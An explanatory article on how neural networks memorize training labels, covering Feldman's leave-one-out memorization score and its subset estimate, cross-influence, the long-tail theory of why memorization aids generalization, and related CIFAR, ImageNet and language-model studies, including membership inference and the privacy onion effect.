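# Memorizable and Generalizable Training Points in Neural Networks, and How Influence Functions Tell Them Apart

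## What a network does with a training point

A neural network that classifies images learns from training points, each of which is an input paired with its label, such as a photo and the word "cat". By the end of training, the network usually labels nearly all of these points correctly. It would have labeled some of them correctly even if they had been left out of training, because the training set contains many similar images. It labels others correctly only because they were in the training set. If one of these points were removed and the network were retrained from scratch, it would probably mislabel that point. Researchers say that the network has memorized the label of such a point.

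### Fitting a training set

CIFAR-10 is a standard test bed for these questions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses it to introduce the subject to philosophers. It contains 60,000 color photos of 32 by 32 pixels, each in one of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The training set has 50,000 of these photos, and researchers keep the rest out of training as a test set to measure how well the network does on new photos.

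To a computer, one of these photos is a list of 3,072 numbers (three color values for each pixel). The network turns that list into ten probabilities, one per class, and it does so by arithmetic with a large stock of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the search for good parameters. In the notation of Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes

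$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

as small as possible over the $n$ training points $(x_i, y_i)$. The function $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the output matches the label. For classification the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. If the network gives a cat photo a probability of 0.9 for "cat", the loss on that photo is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6.

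Training lowers the loss by using its gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew a little. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of photos, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training can take dozens or hundreds of them.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the slopes change as the parameters move, and so gives the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. A small move in a direction of high curvature raises the loss steeply, while the parameters can move far in a direction of low curvature with little change in the loss. A network with 1.65 million parameters is modest by present standards, but its Hessian has about 2.7 trillion entries, so methods that need the curvature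 of a large network have to approximate it.

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is where those regions meet. Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate this with mangoes. If each mango is scored from 0 to 1 for color and for softness, it becomes a point in a square, and a simple classifier draws a straight line across the square with the good mangoes on one side. A neural network also draws a boundary, but in 3,072 dimensions, and its boundary can bend enough to put a single photo on the side that matches its label.

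A network interpolates its training set when it has fitted every training point, or almost every one. The threshold is partly a matter of convention. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, count a network as interpolating once it gives 99.9% of the training points the labels they came with, right or wrong. This criterion measures accuracy, which depends only on whether the given label has the highest predicted probability. The loss can keep falling long after the network meets it, as the probabilities for those labels approach 1. In a stricter sense, a network interpolates only when its predicted probabilities almost match the labels.

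### A typical photo, a rare one and a wrong one

Suppose a training set contains three photos labeled "cat". The first shows a tabby sitting in the middle of the frame, and the set has hundreds of photos like it. The second shows a hairless cat from behind, half under a blanket. Its label is correct, but hardly any other training photo looks similar. The third shows a dog that someone labeled "cat" by accident.

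Real data sets contain all of these kinds of points and many in between. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with chairs in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. An ordinary chair resembles many others, a throne of swords from a television series resembles almost none, and a rocking chair resembles a few that look quite different from most chairs. To find out where actual photos fall in this range, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 10% to 90% of the training set, and ranked every photo by how often the networks that had trained without it classified it correctly. They did the same for CIFAR-100, a similar data set with a hundred classes.

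The photos at the bottom of these rankings included mislabeled ones and odd but correct ones, such as a forest on fire and a fallen bottle. Others were ambiguous, unlike the three cat photos, because the object was hard to make out or easy to confuse with something else. Networks kept failing on the lowest-ranked photos even when trained on 90% of the data, and on some they did worse than guessing. More data can make an ambiguous photo harder, because the regular cases pull the prediction toward the wrong class.

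None of this is visible in the training accuracy, because the tabby, the hairless cat and the dog each add one correct answer. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports that standard training typically fits 95–100% of the training points, including obvious outliers and mislabeled images, even when accuracy on new images is much lower. Wrong labels and outliers are inevitable in any large data set, as *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) points out, so a network that gets close to 100% must be fitting many of them.

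A network usually fits its training points, but it can leave some unfitted when the data set is large. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes, and its training accuracy leveled off near 93%. They suggest that the model was too small to memorize the whole set.

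### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) put memorization at the center of the debate. The researchers replaced the label of every training photo in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so one frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". The labels stayed fixed throughout training. Nothing about the photos helps to predict such labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each photo's label individually.

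Several ordinary networks fitted the random labels anyway. The table compares the same networks trained on true and on random labels, in both cases without the usual measures against overfitting (randomly cropping the photos and penalizing large parameters).

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
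| AlexNet | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | true | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | random | 100.0% | 10.48% |

The networks trained on random labels achieved 10% accuracy on new photos, the same as guessing among ten classes. On the training photos, their accuracy was nearly the same as that of networks trained on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training data when pure noise replaced the photos. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

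The result did not fit well with the standard theory of why learning works. In that theory, accuracy on the training set carries over to new data if the learner chooses from a sufficiently simple class of functions, one too inflexible to fit just anything. The small Inception network has about 33 parameters for every training photo, so its class of functions is not simple on paper. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment also rules out a defense of the theory, that gradient-based training may reach only a small, simple part of that class. If it did, the training error on the random labels would have been high, but it was close to zero. Yet the same procedure that can fit random labels learns to recognize new frogs when the labels are true. They argue that the matter is still open, because newer explanations rely on the "simplicity" of the individual trained network without a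 theorem that connects this property to performance on new data.

What a network can learn from random labels depends on how they are chosen. In some runs, Baygorrea and Gomes gave every handwritten digit in MNIST a wrong label, so that a seven could be labeled anything except "seven". Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below guessing. To avoid the correct answer so consistently, the network must have learned something about the true classes, and its predictions did retain information about them. Labels drawn at random from all ten classes, as in the 2016 experiment, provide no such information, since the true label comes up as often as any other.

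### From networks to single points

A network that can memorize everything does not necessarily do so when the labels are good. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points and checked which examples it got right. With real data, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong. With random inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Some real examples are easy because they share a pattern with many others, and the network learns that pattern before it fits noise.

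They also measured how strongly each training input affected the loss over the course of training, using a tiny network and 1,000 digits. Nearly every example had a large effect on random data, but only some did on real data. The experiment was small, but it shifts attention to differences within one ordinary training set, where some points behave like the random-label photos and others do not.

A network trained only on correct labels also keeps a lot of detail about individual photos. Becker and colleagues gave each ImageNet photo a second, random label and attached one extra layer to the network, trained to predict that label. The layer took the network's internal description of a photo as input but could not change the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed when attached to an untrained network, so the photo-specific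 detail it relied on came from training on the ordinary task.

Fitting a training label does little by itself to determine a network's predictions on surrounding inputs. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting parameters. All 20 gave almost the same predictions on the training photos, but on new photos they confidently contradicted one another. By contrast, 20 networks trained on true labels mostly made similar predictions on new photos. If no pattern supports a label, the network's predictions on nearby inputs depend on its starting parameters.

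Attri and Guth found that the number of times a network needed to train on each photo fell as the training set grew, even with random labels. This means the network does not memorize each photo separately, because then the number would not depend on how many other photos there were. For very large sets, their fitted curve levels off at about 35 passes for random labels and 10 for true ones (to reach 95% training accuracy). They do not know why adding unrelated photos reduces the number of passes needed.

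### Which memorization

Memorization has another meaning in work on language models, where it usually refers to text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Memorization in deep learning*, list seven main definitions and criticize the many papers that use the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". In one definition from privacy research, a model has memorized a string if it produces that string when given the right opening words and the string appears in at most a small number of training documents. The usual worry is that a model will reveal a phone number. Usynin and colleagues note that generative models often reproduce training samples almost verbatim. Memorizing a label is different, because a network can memorize the label "cat" for the photo of the hairless cat without anyone being able to recover the photo from it. From here on, memorization means memorizing a label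 unless stated otherwise.

To decide whether a training point is memorized, researchers usually compare a network trained with the point to one trained without it. The memorization score measures the difference. Retraining on CIFAR-10 without each photo in turn would take 50,000 runs, and more in practice, because two runs on identical data already differ by chance. Influence functions might instead identify the memorized points from a single trained network, because they use the gradients and curvature of the loss to estimate what would change if one point had carried a little less weight.

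## Memorization defined by leaving the point out

Feldman put the comparison between training with a point and training without it into a formula. Let $S$ be the training set and $(x_i, y_i)$ one of its points, and write $S^{\setminus i}$ for the set without that point. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm, which covers the design of the network and all the training settings. Write $q_{\mathcal{A}}(T)$ for the probability that a network gives the input $x_i$ its label $y_i$ after $\mathcal{A}$ trains it on a data set $T$. The memorization score of the point is

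$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = q_{\mathcal{A}}(S) - q_{\mathcal{A}}(S^{\setminus i}).$$

The first term is the probability that a network trained on the full set gives the photo its label, and the second is the same probability when the photo is left out of training. Both are probabilities because runs on the same data differ in their random starting parameters and in the order of the photos. A probability of 0.98 means that 98% of such networks give the photo its label, however confident each one is.

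Suppose that 98% of networks label the hairless cat "cat" after training on that photo, and 15% do so after training without it. The photo's score is 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. The tabby's rates might be 0.99 and 0.98, for a score of 0.01. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5. The score can be negative but rarely is.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe the score as a form of self-influence because it measures a point's effect on the prediction at that same point. If both terms instead use the prediction at another point $j$, while $i$ is still the point included in or left out of the training set, the score becomes the cross-influence of $i$ on $j$.

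Feldman also showed that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, which is the accuracy on training points minus the accuracy on new points. A point is new to any network trained without it, so the second terms of the scores average to the accuracy on new points. A network that fits every CIFAR-100 training photo and labels 76% of new photos correctly therefore has an average memorization score of about 0.24.

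### The cost of leaving out one point at a time

Researchers have to estimate the two probabilities by training many networks and counting how many give the right label. With $N$ networks, the estimate has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. Keeping this to 0.1 can take 25 networks, and keeping it to 0.05 can take 100. The same networks can be used to estimate the first probability for every point, since they train on the full set. The second probability requires a separate batch of networks for each point. With 50,000 points, that makes between 1.25 million and 5 million training runs.

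One run on CIFAR-100 took Feldman and Zhang about four hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 1.25 million runs would take about 570 years on one processor.

### Estimating the score from random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoid most of this work by leaving out many points at once. For CIFAR-100 their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set (35,000 of the 50,000 photos) and train a network on it.
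2. Do this 4,000 times, with a new random draw each time.
3. For each photo, split the networks into those that trained on it (about 2,800) and those that did not (about 1,200).
4. Find the share of each group that gives the photo its label, and subtract the second share from the first.

In symbols, if $I_k$ is the $k$-th random subset, $m$ its size and $h_k$ the network trained on it, the estimate is

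$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}_m(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k].$$

Reusing the networks saves computation, since each one counts toward the scores of all 50,000 photos. The networks trained with a given photo and those trained without it also differ in which other photos they trained on, but these differences are random and largely cancel out over thousands of networks. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. They trained only 2,000 for ImageNet because one run took about 50 hours on eight processors.

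Training each network on 70% of the data is a compromise. A larger subset brings the estimate closer to the original definition, in which a network trains on everything except one point, but it leaves fewer networks that trained without a given photo. With subsets of 99%, there would be only about 40 such networks out of 4,000. With subsets of 50%, the estimate comes close to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what one member adds to every possible group.

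Feldman and Zhang proved a bound on the error. Let $t$ be the number of networks and $p$ the smaller of $m/n$ and $1 - m/n$, which is 0.3 here. The expected squared gap between the estimate and the true value for random subsets of size $m$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)\,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-pt/16}.$$

The first part covers the sampling error in the two shares, and the second covers the small risk that the random draws leave too few networks in one of the groups. With 4,000 networks, the first part is about 0.0012 and the second is negligible, so the typical error (the square root) is at most 0.035. For the 2,000 ImageNet networks, it is at most 0.049. Real errors are smaller because the proof assumes the worst case for every point, whereas most networks give the same answer on most photos.

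The bound applies to the subset version of the score, which differs slightly from the original. Networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 labeled 72.3% of new photos correctly, compared with about 76% for networks trained on the full dataset. By Feldman's averaging result, the subset scores should be about 0.04 higher on average than the original scores, provided both sets of networks fit their own training photos equally well.

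Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, checked a smaller version of the estimator against actual leave-one-out retraining. They picked 150 CIFAR-100 photos at random and, for each one, trained a network without it. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the estimates. Noise in both sets of scores probably lowered the correlation, because each leave-one-out score came from a single pair of runs and the estimates came from only 250 networks.

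Some substitutes for the estimator need less compute. Kozal and colleagues recorded the point in training after which a network always classified a photo correctly. This measure takes a single run and correlated at 0.81 with the estimator, but it matched the leave-one-out scores much less closely than the estimator did. Retraining only the last layer of a network is hundreds of times faster but misses nearly all the memorized points. Researchers still rely on the slow method. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), for example, uses the 2020 scores for CIFAR-100 as the standard for judging a new geometric measure.

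### Where to draw the line

About 32% of the ImageNet training photos, or some 410,000, have an estimated memorization score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 photos score above 0.25. MNIST has far fewer high-scoring points because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

Feldman and Zhang chose the cut-off of 0.25 simply "as a significant level of memorization". They took more care over a second cut-off, for the influence of a training photo on a test photo. Influence estimates cover millions of pairs, nearly all with a true influence close to zero, so noise alone will push some over a low threshold. Feldman and Zhang therefore ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time, and settled on 0.15, where about 82% of the pairs in each selection also appeared in the other. There are only 50,000 memorization estimates, and many are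 large, so noise near the cut-off matters less.

Kozal and colleagues call the 0.25 cut-off "rather arbitrary". They studied how networks forget old photos while learning new classes, and the main trends held when they repeated the experiments with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This gives some support to conclusions about memorized points as a group, but it helps less with a single photo that scores 0.3, which counts as memorized at a cut-off of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

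The set of photos that pass the cut-off is fairly stable. Feldman and Zhang compared two independent sets of 2,000 networks with the same design (ResNet50, a standard image network) and found almost the same memorized photos. When they compared ResNet50 with three other designs, the memorized photos still overlapped heavily, but they differed more when the designs differed more in accuracy. Kozal and colleagues, however, found clearly lower scores in deeper networks, though they warn that those networks overfitted.

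### Copies, recited text and labels that never fit

The definition is harder to interpret when the training set contains copies of a point or the network fails to fit the point. This table illustrates such cases with invented numbers for the cat photos.

| Training point | Networks trained with it | Networks trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, hundreds of similar photos | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
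| Hairless cat, no similar photo | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Hairless cat, one copy elsewhere in the set | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Dog labeled "cat", fitted | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Dog labeled "cat", never fitted | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If the training set contains two copies of the hairless cat photo, removing one leaves the other to teach the network the same label. Each copy therefore scores near zero, although the network would not learn the label if both were removed. Becker and colleagues use such a pair to argue that the score measures a form of generalization rather than memorization, because it depends on whether the network can label a point from the rest of the training set.

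This criticism is reasonable. When a network fits nearly every training point, the first term is close to 1 for all of them, so the score is about 1 minus the second term, which depends only on the other points. Becker and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.08) between the CIFAR-100 scores and their own random-label measure of how much photo-specific detail the network keeps. The score is the more relevant of the two for explaining why a network gives a photo its label, but it applies to only one photo at a time.

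The subset estimator gives a duplicated photo a higher memorization score than the strict leave-one-out definition does. When a random 70% subset leaves out one of two copies, it still includes the other with a probability of about 0.7. If one copy is enough to teach the label, networks trained without the first copy classify the photo correctly with a probability of 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.73. The estimated score is then about 0.25, which is at Feldman and Zhang's cut-off, while strict leave-one-out gives almost zero. With three copies, the estimate falls to about 0.07.

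Real data sets contain many copies. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used an image-matching program to remove 5,275 near-duplicates from the CIFAR-10 training set. They were studying membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a network's output whether a photo was in its training set. The attack works best on memorized photos, because the network's outputs on them change most when they are added to the training set. Duplicates had been masking the five photos that became most exposed after the clean-up. For these photos, removing just one or two duplicates raised the attack's advantage over guessing by 42 percentage points on average.

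A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers often call a passage memorized if the model can recite it. In a typical test, used in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), the model receives the first 32 tokens of a passage and must produce the next 32 word for word, always choosing the most likely token. A model is more likely to recite a passage that appears more often in its training data, and text on the web repeats far more than photos do. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists heavy duplication as a common cause of memorization.

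In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the memorization score to text. Instead of checking whether a model predicts a label correctly, they measured the share of a document's tokens that it predicts correctly from the words before them. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. In the news collection, two notices about newly available stock options, almost identical except for the company and the prices, each scored about 0.04, while a report printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-copy, the score tended to fall as the number of near-copies rose (a correlation of −0.39).

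A model can still reproduce a text after every exact copy is deleted from its training data, because near-copies remain and it can learn the text from those. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on data that did not contain the test passages word for word, and it still completed 74.4% of them exactly.

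A model can recite some text without having memorized it, because any good model could guess it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on passages from its training data and on similar passages it had never trained on. The model exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data. It did this about 24% as often for the unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations are not evidence of memorization. The unseen passages serve as a baseline for how predictable a text is. The second term of the memorization score provides a similar baseline, but it requires retraining.

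A wrong label that the network never fits also has a score near zero, because almost no network produces that label, whether or not it trained on the photo. The same happens with ordinary data. In the news collection, the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, had low scores because even the models that trained on them predicted them poorly. Documents of medium difficulty had the highest scores. A low score can therefore mean either that a point is well supported or that the network failed to learn it, and a researcher has to look at the first term as well to tell which. Zhang and colleagues did this by plotting the sum of the two terms against their difference.

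### The same point under other training algorithms

Both $\mathcal{A}$ and $S$ appear in the formula, and changing either can change the score of a point that has itself stayed the same.

Training time is the simplest example. In the news collection, no document's score fell after the early epochs by more than noise could explain, and about 59% of the documents had scores that rose throughout. The set of memorized documents can therefore differ between a model trained for five epochs and one trained for sixty.

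Penalties on large parameters also affect whether a network memorizes a point. Becker and colleagues trained image networks on a version of ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. With a strong penalty, the networks' accuracy on the wrongly labeled training photos fell close to zero, so they no longer memorized those photos even though the data was the same. Becker and colleagues also designed a penalty that discourages the network from keeping photo-specific detail. A moderate amount of it lowered the fit to the wrong labels while leaving accuracy on the correctly labeled photos high.

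Model size has a similar effect on recitation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares models of the same family with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger model memorized 93–95% of the sequences that the smaller one did, and many others.

### The same point among other data

Kozal and colleagues computed memorization scores for the same photos from the first ten CIFAR-100 classes, using networks trained on 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes. The scores rose as classes were added, and the change was clearest among scores close to 1.

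Kozal and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. They suggest that a network that has to handle many classes learns more general features and has to memorize the photos those features do not cover. A simpler reason may also be that a network is more likely to correctly label a photo it has not trained on when there are only ten possible answers. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

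They also compared 50 classes of CIFAR-100 with half of CIFAR-10. Each set has 25,000 photos, but the average score was above 0.4 for the CIFAR-100 subset and below 0.2 for the CIFAR-10 half. They conclude that the number of classes matters more than the number of photos. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the CIFAR-100 subset has only 500 photos per class and the CIFAR-10 half has about 2,500, so each CIFAR-100 photo has fewer others of its class to support it.

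The strongest evidence that the rest of the data matters comes from Carlini and colleagues, who trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ranked the photos by how easily a membership inference attack could detect them. They then removed the 5,000 photos that were easiest to detect, many of them atypical or mislabeled, and repeated the procedure on the remaining 45,000.

When Carlini and colleagues retrained without the 5,000 exposed photos, some of the remaining 45,000 that had been safe became exposed. Before the removal, at a setting where the attack wrongly flags only 0.01% of photos outside the training set, it detected 1.5% of those inside. If each photo's exposure were fixed, removing the 5,000 would have lowered the detection rate to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%. They named this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed photos uncovers another.

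They ruled out several other explanations. Measurement noise was negligible, since two sets of 100,000 networks gave nearly identical rankings (a correlation of 0.9998). Removing 5,000 random photos hardly changed the attack's success, so the smaller training set was not the cause. The effect also remained after they removed near-duplicates. To test whether removing photos had freed up room for the network to memorize others, they replaced the removed photos with 5,000 randomly labeled photos from CIFAR-100, but the newly exposed photos stayed exposed.

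A small number of neighbors accounted for much of the increase in exposure. Carlini and colleagues looked at the ten photos whose exposure had grown most, leaving out any with duplicates. Removing all 5,000 photos had raised the attack's average advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80 for these ten. Removing just 25 well-chosen photos for each one produced 56% of that increase. For ten randomly chosen photos, the same treatment raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

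These experiments measured attack success rather than the memorization score, but the score can change in the same way. Suppose that a photo of a cat in deep shade has three odd neighbors that help the network to label it. Its score is low while they are in the training set. If they are removed, the second term of Feldman's formula drops and the score rises, although the photo and its label are unchanged. Usynin and colleagues conclude that the memorization of a point is relative. In Feldman's formula, it depends on the training algorithm and the rest of the training set. A list of memorized points therefore holds only for the training set that produced it, and deleting the listed points makes the list out of date.

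## Memorized points that help on new data

A memorization score measures what a training point does for the network's prediction at that same point. It leaves open whether the point helps with any other photo. Sorting training points into "memorizable" and "generalizable" ones hides this gap, because the two words have to cover three different properties:

- The label is unpredictable: a network trained on all the other points would probably get it wrong.
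- The point is redundant: a network trained without it makes about the same predictions everywhere.
- The point helps on new data: networks that train on it do better on photos outside the training set.

The tabby is predictable and redundant. A network learns what a tabby looks like from hundreds of such photos, and any one of them adds almost nothing. The dog labeled "cat" is unpredictable and not redundant, because training on it changes the network's prediction for that photo. It helps with no other photo and may do harm if the network starts to label similar dogs as cats. The hairless cat is as unpredictable as the dog, but memorizing it also helps the network generalize, because the network is then more likely to label another hairless cat correctly.

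### Cross-influence as a second axis

Cross-influence puts a number on this benefit. Write $q_j(T)$ for the probability that a network trained on a data set $T$ gives test photo $j$ its label. The cross-influence of training point $i$ on that photo is then

$$\mathrm{infl}(i, j) = q_j(S) - q_j(S^{\setminus i}).$$

If 60% of networks trained with a particular photo of a hairless cat recognize a hairless cat in a new test photo, and 25% of networks trained without it do, the cross-influence of the training photo on the test photo is 0.35. Feldman and Zhang estimate cross-influence with the same networks they use for the memorization score, by also running each network on the test photos.

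Usynin and colleagues plot each point's self-influence against its largest cross-influence on any test photo. The table shows where the cat photos would fall, again with invented numbers.

| Training point | Self-influence | Largest cross-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hairless cat, with another in the test set | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Hairless cat, with no other in the test set | 0.83 | 0.00 |
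| Dog labeled "cat" | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Only the effect on test photos distinguishes the useful photo of a hairless cat from the mislabeled photo of a dog, and a training algorithm cannot measure that effect because it has no test photos.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman uses this limitation to explain why networks memorize labels that look useless. He models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Bird photos, for example, differ in species, viewpoint, and whether the bird is in the sky or behind leaves. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a large share of the data. The subpopulations need not match any category that a person would name.

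A training set drawn from such a mixture contains many examples of some subpopulations, exactly one of others and none of the rest. Feldman then assumes that a learner often cannot label a subpopulation reliably without at least one example from it. To fit the only example from a subpopulation, the learner therefore has to memorize its label.

How much a model gains on new data by memorizing the only training example from a subpopulation depends on how common that subpopulation is. One of Feldman's examples shows this for a training set of 1,000 points. Half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000. The training set will contain about 184 lone examples from the first group and about 500 from the second. Memorizing one from the first group can raise accuracy on new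 data by 0.1 percentage points, while memorizing one from the second, an outlier, raises it by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

A learner that knew how common each subpopulation was would memorize the 184 points and ignore the 500 outliers. Without that knowledge, a learner can't tell them apart, since each of the 684 points belongs to a subpopulation that appeared once. With two equally likely labels, guessing on all 684 loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. Memorizing them all avoids that loss, and the outliers don't reduce accuracy because their labels are correct. Near-optimal accuracy therefore requires fitting the outliers too.

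### The price of an unfitted point

Feldman's theorem turns the argument into a lower bound on the error. In its simplest form, it is

$$\mathrm{err}(\mathcal{A}) \;\geq\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of lone examples that } \mathcal{A} \text{ fails to fit}],$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach on such data, which may be far above zero. The cost term is

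$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and $n$ is the size of the training set. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ points is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the ratio is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. A learner that mislabels the lone example mislabels the whole subpopulation, and so loses accuracy equal to that frequency on average. In the example with 684 lone points, $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$.

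For a more natural case, Feldman considers a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training points, about 17% of the points are the only examples of their subpopulations, and leaving one unfitted adds at least about $0.47/n$ to the error. In a ten-class problem, an algorithm that does not fit these points has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

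Feldman also proves that if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, so that each one is either common or extremely rare, fitting none of the lone examples increases error on new data only negligibly, even if there are many of them. In this theory, memorization helps when some subpopulations are rare enough to appear once in the training set but common enough to appear again in new data.

The bound also assumes that the learner does not know which subpopulations are common and that the labels give no hint about it. It is an average over randomly generated learning problems, so it does not apply directly to a particular data set such as ImageNet. Labels may be wrong, but the given label must still be more likely than any other, and the extra error from not memorizing shrinks in proportion to that margin. A mislabeled photo among many similar, correctly labeled photos has no such margin,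 so memorizing its label is unnecessary and can do harm.

The most important assumption for neural networks is that fitting an example also changes the predictions for similar ones. Without this, fitting one photo would be useless, because no two photos are identical. Feldman calls this effect coupling and gives it a strength $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the term for the error caused by not fitting. When $\lambda_1$ is 1, the network treats a new member of the subpopulation as it treats the training example, and when it is 0, fitting the example doesn't help on new members. Feldman shows that coupling is strong for nearest-neighbor methods when the subpopulations form tight clusters, and for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, but for deep networks he argues only by analogy.

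### Testing the theory on images

To look for these effects in trained networks, Feldman and Zhang first removed the memorized photos and retrained. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points without the 32% of ImageNet photos that had a memorization score of at least 0.3, and by about 2.6 points without a random 32%. As a group, memorized photos therefore help more than average, but the 0.8-point difference is modest. The comparison is also crude, because a random 32% already includes about a third of the memorized photos, and the memorized set includes mislabeled photos that probably don't help at all.

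In their second test, they searched for individual training photos that help on test photos of the same class, keeping pairs where the training photo had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and a cross-influence on the test photo of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test photos in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
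| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test photos with only one such training photo | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The last row is the most relevant to Feldman's argument, which relies on training points that are the only examples of their kind. Most of the affected test photos depend strongly on a single training photo.

Feldman and Zhang then trained 100 networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set and 100 with every training photo in the pairs removed. Removing the photos lowered accuracy on the 888 test photos in the pairs from 72.14% to 45.38%. A large drop was expected there, since these test photos had been chosen for their sensitivity. The drop across the whole test set, from 76.06% to 73.52%, is more informative. The 888 photos account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test photos barely changed, as one would expect if each removed photo represented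 one small subpopulation.

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same shoot. CIFAR-100 has many of these, so part of the benefit comes from how people collected the data, which weakens this evidence. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were photos that look very similar but don't come from the same set.

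The pairs contain at most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorized photos in CIFAR-100, less than 6%. The rest may be useless, but the test set is too small to tell. If a memorized photo represents a subpopulation that makes up 1/50,000 of the data, a test set of 10,000 photos has only about an 18% chance of including another photo from that subpopulation. The experiment shows that some memorized photos help a great deal, but it cannot determine what share do.

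The pattern extends to some degree from images to language. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the analysis and reported that the most memorized training points tend to be atypical, at least in sentiment classification and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

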